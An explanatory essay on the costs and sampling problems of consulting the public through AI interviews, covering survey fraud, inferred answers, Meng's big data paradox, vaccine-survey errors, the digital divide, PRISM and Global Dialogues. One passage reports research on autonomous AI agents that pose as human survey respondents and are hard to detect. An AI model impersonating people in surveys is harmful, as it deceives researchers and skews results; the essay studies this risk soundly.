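The model's cost would grow faster than the length of the interview, because the software resends the growing transcript with each call. Sam Altman's two-hour conversation would be 12 times as long as the short version and take 144 calls instead of 12. It would use about 1.3 million input tokens and cost $2.78 on Sonnet 5.5 without caching, 38 times the price of the short version. Paying the participant for two hours would still cost more, at $24.

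### Why a company's own users are nearly free

The idea that a mass consultation can be cheap assumes that participants are unpaid and already use the product. The two largest costs in the table then almost disappear, leaving about 12 cents a person, or roughly $117,000 for a million people, plus the fixed cost.

Recruitment costs depend on the price of an invitation and on how many people accept it. If a letter costs $1 to print and post, each participant costs $20 to recruit when 5% of recipients take part, and $100 when 1% do. A pop-up window costs almost nothing to show, so even a very low acceptance rate has little effect on the budget, though it may greatly affect the result. The company also has the user's account, knows which language they use, and has a chat window open in front of them. Claude users may take part without payment because they are curious about the company or hope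 it will act on a complaint.

A public body that wants to hear from everyone else has none of these advantages. It has to find people, explain who is asking, and give them a reason to spend ten minutes answering. Some people can't take part online at all. The formula above uses the same cost for every participant, but the marginal cost would rise once the easy volunteers ran out. Twelve cents is a fair estimate for another willing Claude user, but multiplying it by 8 billion wouldn't give the cost of consulting everyone in the world.

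Participants in unpaid interviews still bear the cost of their own time. A million ten-minute interviews take about 167,000 hours, worth $2 million at Prolific's recommended rate.

### Participants who aren't people

Paying participants attracts fraud, and language models have made it much easier to fake survey responses. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an autonomous AI agent that answers online surveys as a person would. His abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), a response from the survey company Verasight, describes such agents as virtually undetectable. It adds that they answer substantive questions differently from humans,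 so they could bias a result without anyone noticing.

If a model can ask the questions for a few cents, another model can answer them for a similar amount, and the person running it collects the $2 meant for a participant. An unpaid consultation offers no such profit, but if its results were going to shape a widely used AI system, a company, government or campaign might have other reasons to fill it with invented people.

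Other survey researchers think Westwood overstates the danger. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a false identity on a research panel over time. It argues that Westwood demonstrated only the second. Panels such as Prolific record each member's past behaviour, check their devices and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys, so an agent would have to do more than pass one questionnaire. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot test his claims.

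One of the people who replied to Westwood's paper works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published the paper rejected their reply. The distinction still seems right to me for panels, but it is less reassuring for a mass consultation.

The defences depend on knowing a member's history, and an open website has no history for its visitors. A company that interviews its own users is better placed because it can see how long an account has existed and what it has been used for.

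fg-zettelkasten's *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (2026) summarises a later essay in *Nature* that shares four authors with the reply. The essay treats synthetic respondents as a genuine risk, but one that survey research may be able to absorb, as it has absorbed earlier changes in technology.

Checks cost money and drive away some real people. On a panel, the customer pays for them through the platform fee, which according to Prolific helps cover trust and safety measures. People screened out by a study's own questions also receive a small payment. An organiser without a panel would have to buy identity checks separately. Rothschild and colleagues put no price on them, but suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $1 and one genuine person in five gives up when asked for it. To finish with a million participants, the organiser must check 1.25 million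 people and spend $1.25 million, about 17 times the cost of the model. It must also recruit 25% more people than it would without the check.

The 250,000 people who leave would probably differ from those who stay. Some have no identity document, and others don't want to attach their name to what they think about a government or an AI company. A stricter check would keep out more fake participants but also lose more of these people.

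### Asking less and inferring the rest

Organisers could also save money by asking each person fewer questions and predicting their other answers. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement they might agree or disagree with. Researchers fill in some cells by asking people, and a model called STUMP estimates the others. The paper measures data efficiency as the total number of cells divided by the number of answers collected.

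Its main claim is that this efficiency grows with scale, because the number of answers needed from each person stays constant as people and statements are added. Suppose every participant writes one statement and votes on 20 of the others'. With 1,000 participants, the table has a million cells and the researchers collect 20,000 votes, an efficiency of 50. With a million participants, it has a trillion cells and they collect 20 million votes, an efficiency of 50,000. Filling in that table by asking would be impossible, because at five seconds a statement, each person would need 58 days without sleep to vote on them all.

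In this example, efficiency rises because the table gets bigger. Each participant still casts 20 votes, so the millionth participant costs as much as the first. STUMP can reduce payment by shortening the time each person spends, but the organiser still has to recruit and check everyone.

STUMP combines a language model with a latent factor model, a method also used to recommend films. The latent factor model uses the votes to learn a short list of numbers for each person and each statement, then predicts whether a person will agree with a statement from how well their lists match. The language model adds information about what the statements mean, which helps STUMP generalize to new topics and languages.

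Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, uses this kind of inference. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that participants answer an open question and then vote on a random selection of other people's answers. They have too little time and attention to vote on most of the answers, so a model infers the missing votes before the platform picks out statements that represent the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the reported accuracy as 75 to 80%. How good that is depends on the statements. If 70% of votes are "agree", always guessing "agree" will be right 70% of the time.

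The method assumes that people's opinions follow patterns, so a person's answers to a few questions reveal much about their other views. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes and predict one attitude from another. The model did better when the two statements were similar, but still did well when they were about quite different subjects.

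It also assumes that the patterns hold for each person. When someone has an unusual combination of views, a model will tend to replace their answers with more typical ones. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) warns that biased models could reinforce stereotypes in this way if people applied them broadly. Opinions on a new issue would be hard to predict for almost anyone, because they haven't yet settled into a pattern. The table has rows only for people who joined, so completing it doesn't correct for those who stayed away.

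Recent work tries to reduce the number of people asked as well as the number of questions. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions some members of a group and infers the others' answers. A language model picks the next question, choosing the one that should reduce uncertainty most. A neural network that links people to their demographic traits and known answers picks a varied set of respondents and predicts the missing answers. The team trained the system on survey respondents from the American South and tested it on respondents from the West, scoring its predictions on questions it had never asked.

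When the system could ask only 10% of the group in each round, it beat the best alternative by 12.6 to 17.1% on a national election survey. Using a language model alone to fill gaps, without the links between people, did not reliably help. The system's absolute accuracy was still modest. In one comparison, after four rounds, it predicted 48.8% of answers correctly when it asked 10% of people and 50.7% when it asked half of them. The questions were multiple-choice, so random guessing would often score below 50%.

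The gain was much larger for some people than that small overall figure suggests. Ding and colleagues found that for the 5% of respondents whose predictions improved most with real answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 56.1% as the share of people asked went from 10% to 50%. An organiser who looked only at the average would conclude that asking more people was hardly worth the money, and predictions would stay poor for the people who most needed the extra answers.

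## Why a very large sample can still misrepresent people

If each additional volunteer costs about 12 cents, a company can afford a far larger sample than any polling firm would pay for. But the extra answers may not make the results more accurate, as the American magazine Literary Digest found with its 1936 presidential election poll.

The *Literary Digest* had used its own polls to pick the winner of five presidential elections in a row. In 1936 it mailed mock ballots to about 10 million people and got nearly 2.4 million back. The final count, reprinted on the history website History Matters, was 1,293,669 for Alf Landon, the Republican challenger, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt, so the magazine forecast a Landon victory. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote, and the *Digest* closed two years later.

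George Gallup, a pioneer of smaller polls with planned samples, blamed the *Literary Digest*'s 1936 polling error on its mailing list. The list came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, so during the Depression it favoured the well-off. Many textbooks repeat this explanation. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked it against a May 1937 poll by Gallup's organisation, which asked people how they had voted and whether they had received and returned a *Digest* ballot. Most people with a telephone or a car had voted for Roosevelt. But nearly a third of the Landon supporters on the list had returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of the Roosevelt supporters. The *Digest* underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 19.6 points. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 of those points to the list and 13.7 to who chose to reply.

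The evidence is thin. Only 764 people in the 1937 poll said they had received a ballot, and 64% of them claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24%, so Lusinchi had to weight the data to correct for this. Still, the evidence suggests that the *Digest* poll would have been wrong even with a perfect mailing list.

### Three numbers that make up the error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) showed that the error in any survey average is the product of three numbers. For a yes-or-no question, the derivation starts with two values for each person in the population. G is 1 if the person would answer yes and 0 if no. R is 1 if the person took part in the survey and 0 if not. The average of R is f, the share of the population that took part.

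1. The true result is the average of G over the whole population.
2. The survey's result is the number of participants who said yes, divided by the number of participants. Dividing both by the size of the population turns this into (average of R × G) / f.
3. The error is the survey's result minus the true one, which is (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f.
4. The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of whether the two tend to be high together. A covariance always equals the correlation between two things multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of each.
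5. Because R is always 0 or 1, its spread is √(f(1 − f)). Putting that in and dividing by f gives the final form.

**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and answering yes, and σ is the spread of the answers. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when opinion splits evenly and gets smaller as people agree more.

For example, suppose five people in a population of ten would say yes, and four people take part, three of whom say yes. The survey result is 75%, but the true figure is 50%. The average of R × G is 0.3 and f is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing by 0.4 gives an error of 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

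The identity is exact however the sample was collected, as long as people report their answers accurately. Meng calls ρ the "data defect correlation", and most of his paper is about how small it has to be.

In a random sample, a person's answer has no effect on their chance of selection, so any correlation between the two is due to chance. Its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the population, or roughly 0.00001 for 8 billion people. This cancels the effect of population size in the second term, so the typical error becomes σ/√n, where n is the number of participants. A sample of volunteers would have such a small correlation only by a remarkable coincidence.

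### Eighty million volunteers

Suppose 80 million people out of 8 billion answer a question about AI on which humanity is evenly split, and the correlation between taking part and saying yes is 0.005. Then f is 0.01 and

error = 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

The survey reports 52.5% when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of 400 people also has a typical error of 2.5 points (0.5/√400), so the 80 million answers have an *effective sample size* of about 400, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. Dividing the spread by the error and squaring the result gives this number. By the same arithmetic, the 2.3 million ballots that the *Digest* counted for Landon and Roosevelt were only as accurate as about six random ones.

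The usual margin of error for 80 million answers is about 0.01 points. An organiser who reported 52.5% with that margin would be wrong by more than 200 times the margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

A correlation of 0.005 is negligible in everyday terms. It means that 1.05% of the people who would say yes take part, compared with 0.95% of those who would say no, which gives 42 million yes answers and 38 million no answers. Meng took the figure from the answers of Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey that YouGov ran before the 2016 election, mostly with members of its opt-in panel. The figure describes the answers before weighting.

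Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help. If ten times as many took part, with participation rates of 10.5% and 9.5% on the two sides, the result would still be 52.5%. (In the formula, the second term shrinks, but the correlation grows enough to offset it.) New volunteers improve the estimate when they come disproportionately from the underrepresented side, or when the sample gets close to including everyone. Meng compares a survey that selects 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those selected with a self-reported database that covers 80% of the population. He would probably trust the database, but if it covered only 50%, he would no longer be confident. A chatbot with a billion users reaches far less than half of humanity.

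Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, because its data include only people who took part. The calculation requires the true answer from an outside source, which opinion surveys rarely have.

### Five million answers about a vaccine

The American vaccination campaign of 2021 offered a rare chance to check survey answers against official records. Several surveys asked people whether they had had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled official counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the surveys with the official count.

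| Survey | Answers, January to May 2021 | How people got the invitation | Share of invitees who took part | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 4,525,633 | Facebook news feed | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 606,615 | text message or email | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 11,421 | standing panel, recruited by post | 50% | 4.2 points |

Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran the largest of the three surveys, which collected about 250,000 answers a week. The US Census Bureau's survey collected about 75,000 in each wave, and the Axios-Ipsos poll only about 1,000. The Axios-Ipsos poll had the widest margin of error, and its range included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's margins were too small to see on a graph, and its range never came near the official figure. In April, its 250,000 weekly answers had an effective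 sample size of less than 10.

Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, but 99% of them ignored the message, so random selection did little to make the respondents representative. The people who answered were also better educated than American adults as a whole. Those with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, and they were much less likely than other adults to have had a vaccine dose.

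Other factors can explain only part of the gap. The official count could be wrong, but a 10% error would shift the figure by at most ten points, and the two big surveys were off by 14 and 17. The Axios-Ipsos poll also worded its question differently. It asked whether people personally knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and one of the answers was "Yes, I have received the vaccine." Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

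Being small does not make a sample accurate, either. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues repeated the comparison in India in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). The Facebook survey there collected about 25,000 answers a week, but its effective sample size was 2. A telephone survey of 2,700 people, chosen by probability sampling, did better but still had a typical error of 16 points, which gave it an effective sample size of 9. The Axios-Ipsos poll did well because its organisers had recruited carefully and half of the people they invited replied.

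### Asking only people who use AI

No agency keeps an official count of what people think about AI. The nearest substitute is a survey that includes both users and non-users, such as Anthropic's Public Record, a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans. Anyone can use it to check how far a sample of only AI users would have misrepresented the public.

A study of only people who use AI at work every day would have badly misjudged American opinion on some questions. Anthropic found that 64% of Americans worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 54% of daily work users and 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. The study's estimate would therefore have been ten points too low. If the national figure is right, the study would be about as accurate on this question as a random sample of 23 people, whether it had a thousand participants or a hundred million. Daily work users were also ten points less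 worried than Americans overall about people becoming unable to think for themselves (46% against 56%).

A sample of AI users would have represented Americans' views on the role of government well. Anthropic looked separately at the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They were more often young, male, urban and college-educated than other people, and less worried about every harm the survey listed. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, almost the same as the 71% of all Americans. They also gave similar answers about which areas the government should act in. But they were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop, which is also a policy question. Without the wider survey, it would have been hard to know which of their answers reflected the public's views.

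A sample of all AI users would probably be less misleading than a sample of the keenest users. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week. If the other 35% worry about jobs as much as the people in Anthropic's survey who didn't use AI at all, about 61% of weekly users would have to be worried to produce the national figure of 64%, a gap of three points. This estimate is rough because the two surveys took place six months apart and defined use differently. It suggests that, for an American consultation inside a chatbot, which users accept the invitation could matter more than the absence of non-users, much as who replied mattered more than who was on the mailing list in 1936.

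The Public Record has a milder form of the same weakness. Its respondents came from an online panel they had chosen to join. Anthropic correctly labels the national margin of 0.6 points as sampling error, which is how much the result would vary by chance between samples like this one. The margin doesn't account for any difference between panel members and everyone else.

Neither YouGov's quotas nor Anthropic's weights took account of how much people used AI, and people who answer online surveys may well use it more than others of the same age and education. If people who use AI daily at work replaced non-users in a tenth of the sample, the figure for worry about jobs would fall by 1.6 points, well over twice the stated margin. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between daily work users (54%) and non-users (70%), but it does mean that a difference of a point or two in this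 survey tells us little.

### "People" and "interviewees"

Anthropic's study of Claude users had no comparison group of non-users, so its correction mattered. The statement that 67% of *interviewees* were positive about AI describes 80,508 transcripts, and it can be wrong only if Claude misjudged what people had written. Extending that figure to *people* in general makes it an estimate for about 8 billion, to which Meng's identity applies. The fraction interviewed, f, was about one in 100,000, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 315. At that value, a correlation of less than 0.001 between taking part and liking AI would make the estimate wrong by ten percentage points.

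Taking part in the interviews is likely to be correlated with favorable views of AI because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the interviewees had already found AI worth using. Asking about hopes before concerns may also have led them to dwell on the positive, and that effect would remain even with a perfect random sample.

Selection makes the regional results hard to interpret too. In every country, at least 60% of interviewees were positive, and enthusiasm was highest in poorer regions. About 76% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa were positive, compared with 64% in Western Europe. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies may see new technology as a way to get ahead, or that AI has not yet affected their jobs. It also suggests that Claude's users are probably early adopters. If only a few people in a country use Claude, they are likely to be unusually keen on technology, and the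 country will look enthusiastic whatever the rest of its population thinks. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

The interviews and the Public Record both took place in late 2025, but they asked their questions in different ways, so comparing their results on jobs tells us little about how Claude users differ from the public. In the interviews, 22% raised jobs and the economy as a concern, while 64% in the Public Record worried about job loss.

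The interviewer asked an open question about concerns, so participants had to bring up jobs themselves. The Public Record listed possible harms, and Anthropic counted anyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher on a five-point scale as worried. Someone who had never thought about AI and employment before seeing the list could therefore be counted, while an interviewee who cared about jobs but more about privacy might not have mentioned jobs at all.

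The format of the question probably matters more here than who answered it. Among North American interviewees, 25% raised jobs and the economy, while 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day said they were worried about job loss when they saw it on the list. Both groups use AI, yet their answers are 29 points apart. Within the Public Record, where everyone got the same question, daily work users and the whole country differ by ten points.

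Anthropic also notes that the percentages for hopes and fears in the Public Record aren't comparable, because respondents could choose only three hopes but as many fears as they liked. To find out how Claude users differ from the public, the company would have to ask both groups the same questions, in the same words and order.

### What weighting can repair

Organisers of large surveys know that their samples are lopsided, and they usually say they can correct for this by weighting the answers. Weighting works for traits they have measured, such as age.

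Weighting fails when willingness to take part depends on something the weights don't account for. Imagine that half of all women over 60 like AI, and that those who like it are twice as likely as the rest to accept an invitation to talk about it. Two-thirds of the older women in the sample will then like AI. Counting each of them three times gives older women their proper share of the total, but it also triples the influence of a group that overrepresents people who like AI.

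The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by education, age, sex, state, race and household size, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Political allegiance may have been part of the reason, since it was related both to whether people got vaccinated and to whether they answered surveys, but the law bars the Bureau from asking about it.

Bradley and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the careful weights in one wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll with weights based only on age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly used. The poll then overestimated vaccination by 2 points instead of 1, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the small poll's advantage therefore came from how its organisers had found people.

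Weighting works best on a trait closely tied to the answer. The *Digest* had asked people how they voted in 1932, and weighting on that would have shown Roosevelt winning, though the error would still have been very large. For a study of attitudes to AI, the obvious trait is how often people use it, and weighting on that would be a sensible addition to the Public Record. It can't correct a study conducted entirely inside Claude, which has no non-users to count more heavily.

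Weighting also reduces precision, because when some answers count much more than others, the result depends on fewer people. A simple random sample of 51,993 would have a margin of about 0.4 points. The Public Record's margin is 0.6 points, presumably because of uneven weights, and a random sample of about 27,000 would have the same margin. The Census survey lost more precision, with each wave of 75,000 only as precise as a random sample of about 16,000. This loss is acceptable if the weights remove a lot of bias. Meng objects that they rarely remove enough, because in a large population even a tiny remaining correlation outweighs everything gained from the sample's size.

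### Where size does help

The people who built the Facebook survey accept that it overestimated vaccination, but deny that its 250,000 answers were no more informative than a handful. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, explain that they designed it to detect sudden local rises in symptoms, not to measure national totals. If a survey's estimates are 15 points too high in every state, it will still show which state has the lowest vaccination rate.

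To measure how well it did this, they simulated random samples of different sizes to find how large one had to be to rank the 50 states by vaccination as accurately as their survey did. On 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date, it took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. By the summer it took 15,000 to 20,000. A survey that is almost worthless for one purpose can therefore still be useful for another, though even here a far smaller random sample would have been as accurate.

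Yang and colleagues found the same for changes over time. The Facebook survey had an effective sample size of 15 for measuring the American vaccination rate, but about 10,000 for measuring the change from one week to the next. Its effective sample size for measuring the difference between men and women was about 2,000, although it understated the gap.

Bradley and colleagues had objected that the big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This is consistent with a typical error of only 0.7 points in the weekly change, because an error of that size in the same direction every week would add up to about ten points over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied.

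All of these comparisons depend on the bias being similar in each place, group or week, which is doubtful for a worldwide study of AI users. In 2021, 87% of American adults were active on Facebook, compared with 40% of Indian adults, and three-quarters of the Indian users were men. The Facebook survey typically overestimated vaccination by 16 percentage points in the United States and 39 in India. Comparing the two countries would therefore have shown a 23-point gap where none existed, or hidden a real one of the same size. Claude's users probably vary at least as much from country to country.

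The population of AI users also changes quickly. Rainie and Anderson put weekly use of language models among American adults at 52% in early 2025, and the figure for May 2026 was 65%. If a company interviewed its users every year, their average opinion could shift because more cautious people had joined, even if nobody had changed their mind.

A very large sample is more clearly useful for describing small groups. The Public Record included 2,717 people who used AI daily both at work and at home, enough to estimate a percentage for this group to within about two points, before accounting for weighting and any bias in the panel. A survey of 1,000 people would have included about 52 of them, and the margin of nearly 14 points would have been too wide to show that they agreed with the public about government involvement. In the interviews, 3% of participants raised harms to children and other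 vulnerable people. That is about 2,400 conversations, from which a researcher could learn a great deal. How common the concern is among people who don't use Claude remains unknown.

Some studies don't need to estimate what share of people hold each view. A company writing rules for a chatbot may mainly want to know what kinds of objection exist, so it can address each one. One person who explains why a rule would harm them gives the company a reason to reconsider, whether 1% or 30% of humanity shares the objection. Self-selection does less harm here because an over-represented view still adds only one entry to the list of objections. This is probably the best defence of Anthropic's interviews, though it applies to the variety of answers collected, not to the percentages at the top of the company's report.

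A study that aims to list the views people hold rarely needs tens of thousands of participants. With 3,000 random interviews, there is a 95% chance of reaching at least one person with a view that one in 1,000 people hold. With 80,000, researchers would expect to reach 80. A self-selected sample can do as well if people with that view are as willing to take part as anyone else. But a study conducted through a chatbot will miss any view held only by people who refuse to use chatbots, however long it runs. Interviewing 50 of those people would add more to the list than interviewing another 50,000 Claude users.

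## Who is left out

Many more people have no way to use a chatbot than refuse to use one. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. The other two billion can't receive an invitation sent through an app. A consultation loses more people at each later step because they have no account, don't speak a language the model handles well, can't spare half an hour, or don't want to help an AI company.

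### Two billion people offline

ITU (2026) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, the share is 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural areas, 79% among men and 74% among women, and 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else. A consultation that recruits online will therefore tend to miss poor people, rural people and, to a lesser extent, women and older people.

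Africa has the lowest share of people online, at 42%, compared with 87% to 93% in Europe, the Americas and a group of former Soviet states, according to Life.ru's *Четверть человечества до сих пор живёт без интернета* (2026), a Russian news report on the ITU figures. But Asia and the Pacific have more people offline than Africa does. ITU (2025) put internet use there at 77%, which leaves about a billion of the region's roughly 4.4 billion people offline.

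Most people who are offline live within reach of a network, since 97% of humanity has at least 3G coverage, but many can't afford to use it or don't know how. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual target of 2%. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* reports that mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Some of the others presumably go online with a borrowed phone. ITU would count them as internet users, but they may not want to tell an AI interviewer their worries on a relative's phone.

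The number of people offline fell from 2.1 billion to 2 billion in the past year. At that pace, everyone would be online in about 20 years, but the last people to connect will probably be the hardest to reach. Internet use in low-income countries seems to have risen from 23% in ITU's 2025 figures to 32% in 2026, but ITU revises its estimates as new data arrive, so part of that rise may come from better counting.

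### Online but still out of reach

No single chatbot reaches most internet users. Even an invitation inside ChatGPT, which has a billion monthly users, would miss more than five billion people who are online. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, where about one in six people worldwide live. Anthropic's interviewees came from 159 countries, but that count includes any country with at least one participant.

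An organiser can avoid this problem by recruiting from a research panel, but panels have few members in much of the world. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people to talk to chatbots and rate the answers. Outside Britain and the United States, they set up a separate study in every country with more than one eligible worker, and only 33 countries met that standard.

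Language also excludes people. If a consultation runs in a few major languages, someone whose first language is Quechua can take part in Spanish, but only if they speak it well enough to explain what they value. People with more schooling are more likely to speak it that well. Literacy has a similar effect, since hundreds of millions of adults can't read, and writing an answer to an open question is harder than reading the question. A chat window can also be slow or unusable for someone who is blind or has difficulty typing.

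People also need free time to take part. Anthropic asked its users for 10 to 15 minutes, and the PRISM tasks took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour, or about £10.50 on average. That makes up for some lost earnings, but people without childcare or a quiet room may still be unable to take part.

People who distrust AI companies may refuse to take part even when they have time. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. These participants had agreed to spend half an hour discussing AI. People with stronger objections may have ignored the invitation, and the organiser cannot tell them apart from people who were busy. An AI company is therefore badly placed to measure distrust of itself through its own product.

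Children make up nearly 30% of humanity, but most consultations about AI exclude them. Kirk and colleagues, for example, admitted only adults. The Global Dialogues asked adults about children instead. It found that 80.7% considered AI a valuable educational tool, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% wanted to discourage such attachments. Parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions (54.5% against 42.2%). Adults can consider what would be good for a child, but none of them grew up with a chatbot that could hold a conversation. Researchers could at least interview teenagers, with their parents' consent. No method can reach people not yet born, so organisers can only ask the living what they think they owe to later generations.

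### What the first attempts found

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of consulting the public, and they ran into several of these barriers. The teams were chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with greater support for how AI models behave. Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide, the gap between people with good access to technology and people without it. The recruitment platforms they considered either didn't reach the right places or weren't available there.

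Even when projects included people from poorer countries, the tools didn't always work well for them. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing its online and in-person focus groups because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed worse in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major Philippine languages. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, tried to give people a better reason to take part by building a platform that paid African artists and designers for teaching AI systems about their work and backgrounds.

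Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people, who were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas so that each region had a similar number of people, and balanced the sexes where they could. Participants had to speak English, and the whole sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

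Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk with the chatbots about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer without knowing which model wrote it. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in total.

The ranking of the models depended on who did the scoring. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement was probably due to chance, because rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

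A second experiment tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. The researchers drew panels at random from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger panels usually made better choices. Models chosen by panels of 100 men tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size.

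More troublingly, panels of 100 white people made choices that suited the whole population slightly better, on average, than those of mixed panels, but left people who weren't white worse off. An organiser who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this harm.

Newer systems have replaced the 21 models, so the rankings no longer matter. The experiment still shows that a company can sincerely ask people what they prefer and build the wrong product because it asked the wrong people. Better sampling also has limits. Even the most popular model among Americans was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside the others, so any single choice would have disappointed many people.

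### What Global Dialogues represents

The Collective Intelligence Project has since gone further than PRISM in recruiting people from around the world. It launched Global Dialogues in February 2025 and consulted about 1,000 people every two months that year. Prolific recruits the participants, and the sessions run on Remesh. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study published by Prolific, describes the recruitment:

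1. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, for instance, so it gets 85 of 1,000 places.
2. In regions with many panel members, Prolific also sets quotas by country and sex.
3. In regions with few members, people from any country in the region can take a place, first come, first served.
4. Staff track how fast each group fills up, advertise again where numbers are low, message members directly, and reassign places that remain empty.

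The organisers use software and human reviewers to translate the questions into seven languages, and Remesh translates participants' answers during the 30-minute session. Banks says the process takes one to two weeks, from writing questions to first results.

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the participants in Global Dialogues "a representative sample of the globe". Replying to a reader's question about its methods, it described one round as a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries, an average of 14 per country. Even if organisers chose those 14 at random, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be compatible with anything from 24% to 76%. A country of 50 million people has only 0.6% of the world's population, so its proportional share of the sample would be six people. Global Dialogues therefore can't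 be used to measure what Kenyans or Canadians think, and a claim about one country based on a single round deserves no weight.

The sample might still describe the world as a whole. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested this with a score that compares the make-up of a sample with that of a population. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, so this is an unusually frank assessment of the organisation's own work. The formula is:

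**score = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|**

Here p is a group's share of the sample, q is its share of the population, and Σ means the sum of the differences over all groups. If half of a population lives in the countryside but only 10% of the sample does, the differences for rural and urban people are 0.4 each and the score is 0.6. To match the population, the organiser would have to replace 40% of the sample with people from the countryside.

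Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. The country score means that two in five participants would have had to come from a different country for the sample to be representative. The scores were lower still when Hadfield combined traits. The table compares them with scores for the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey that uses probability samples.

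| Average per round | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,075 | 57,600 |
| Countries | 59 | 40 |
| Score for country and religion | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Score for country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Score for country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Effective sample size for country, gender and age | 189 | 5,695 |

The score of 0.34 is not as low as it looks, because even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only 0.79. Combining country, gender and age creates 2,699 groups, more than 1,000 people can fill. Global Dialogues also scores higher than the World Values Survey because it includes more countries. But the World Values Survey interviews far more people in each country, so its results for the countries it covers are much more precise.

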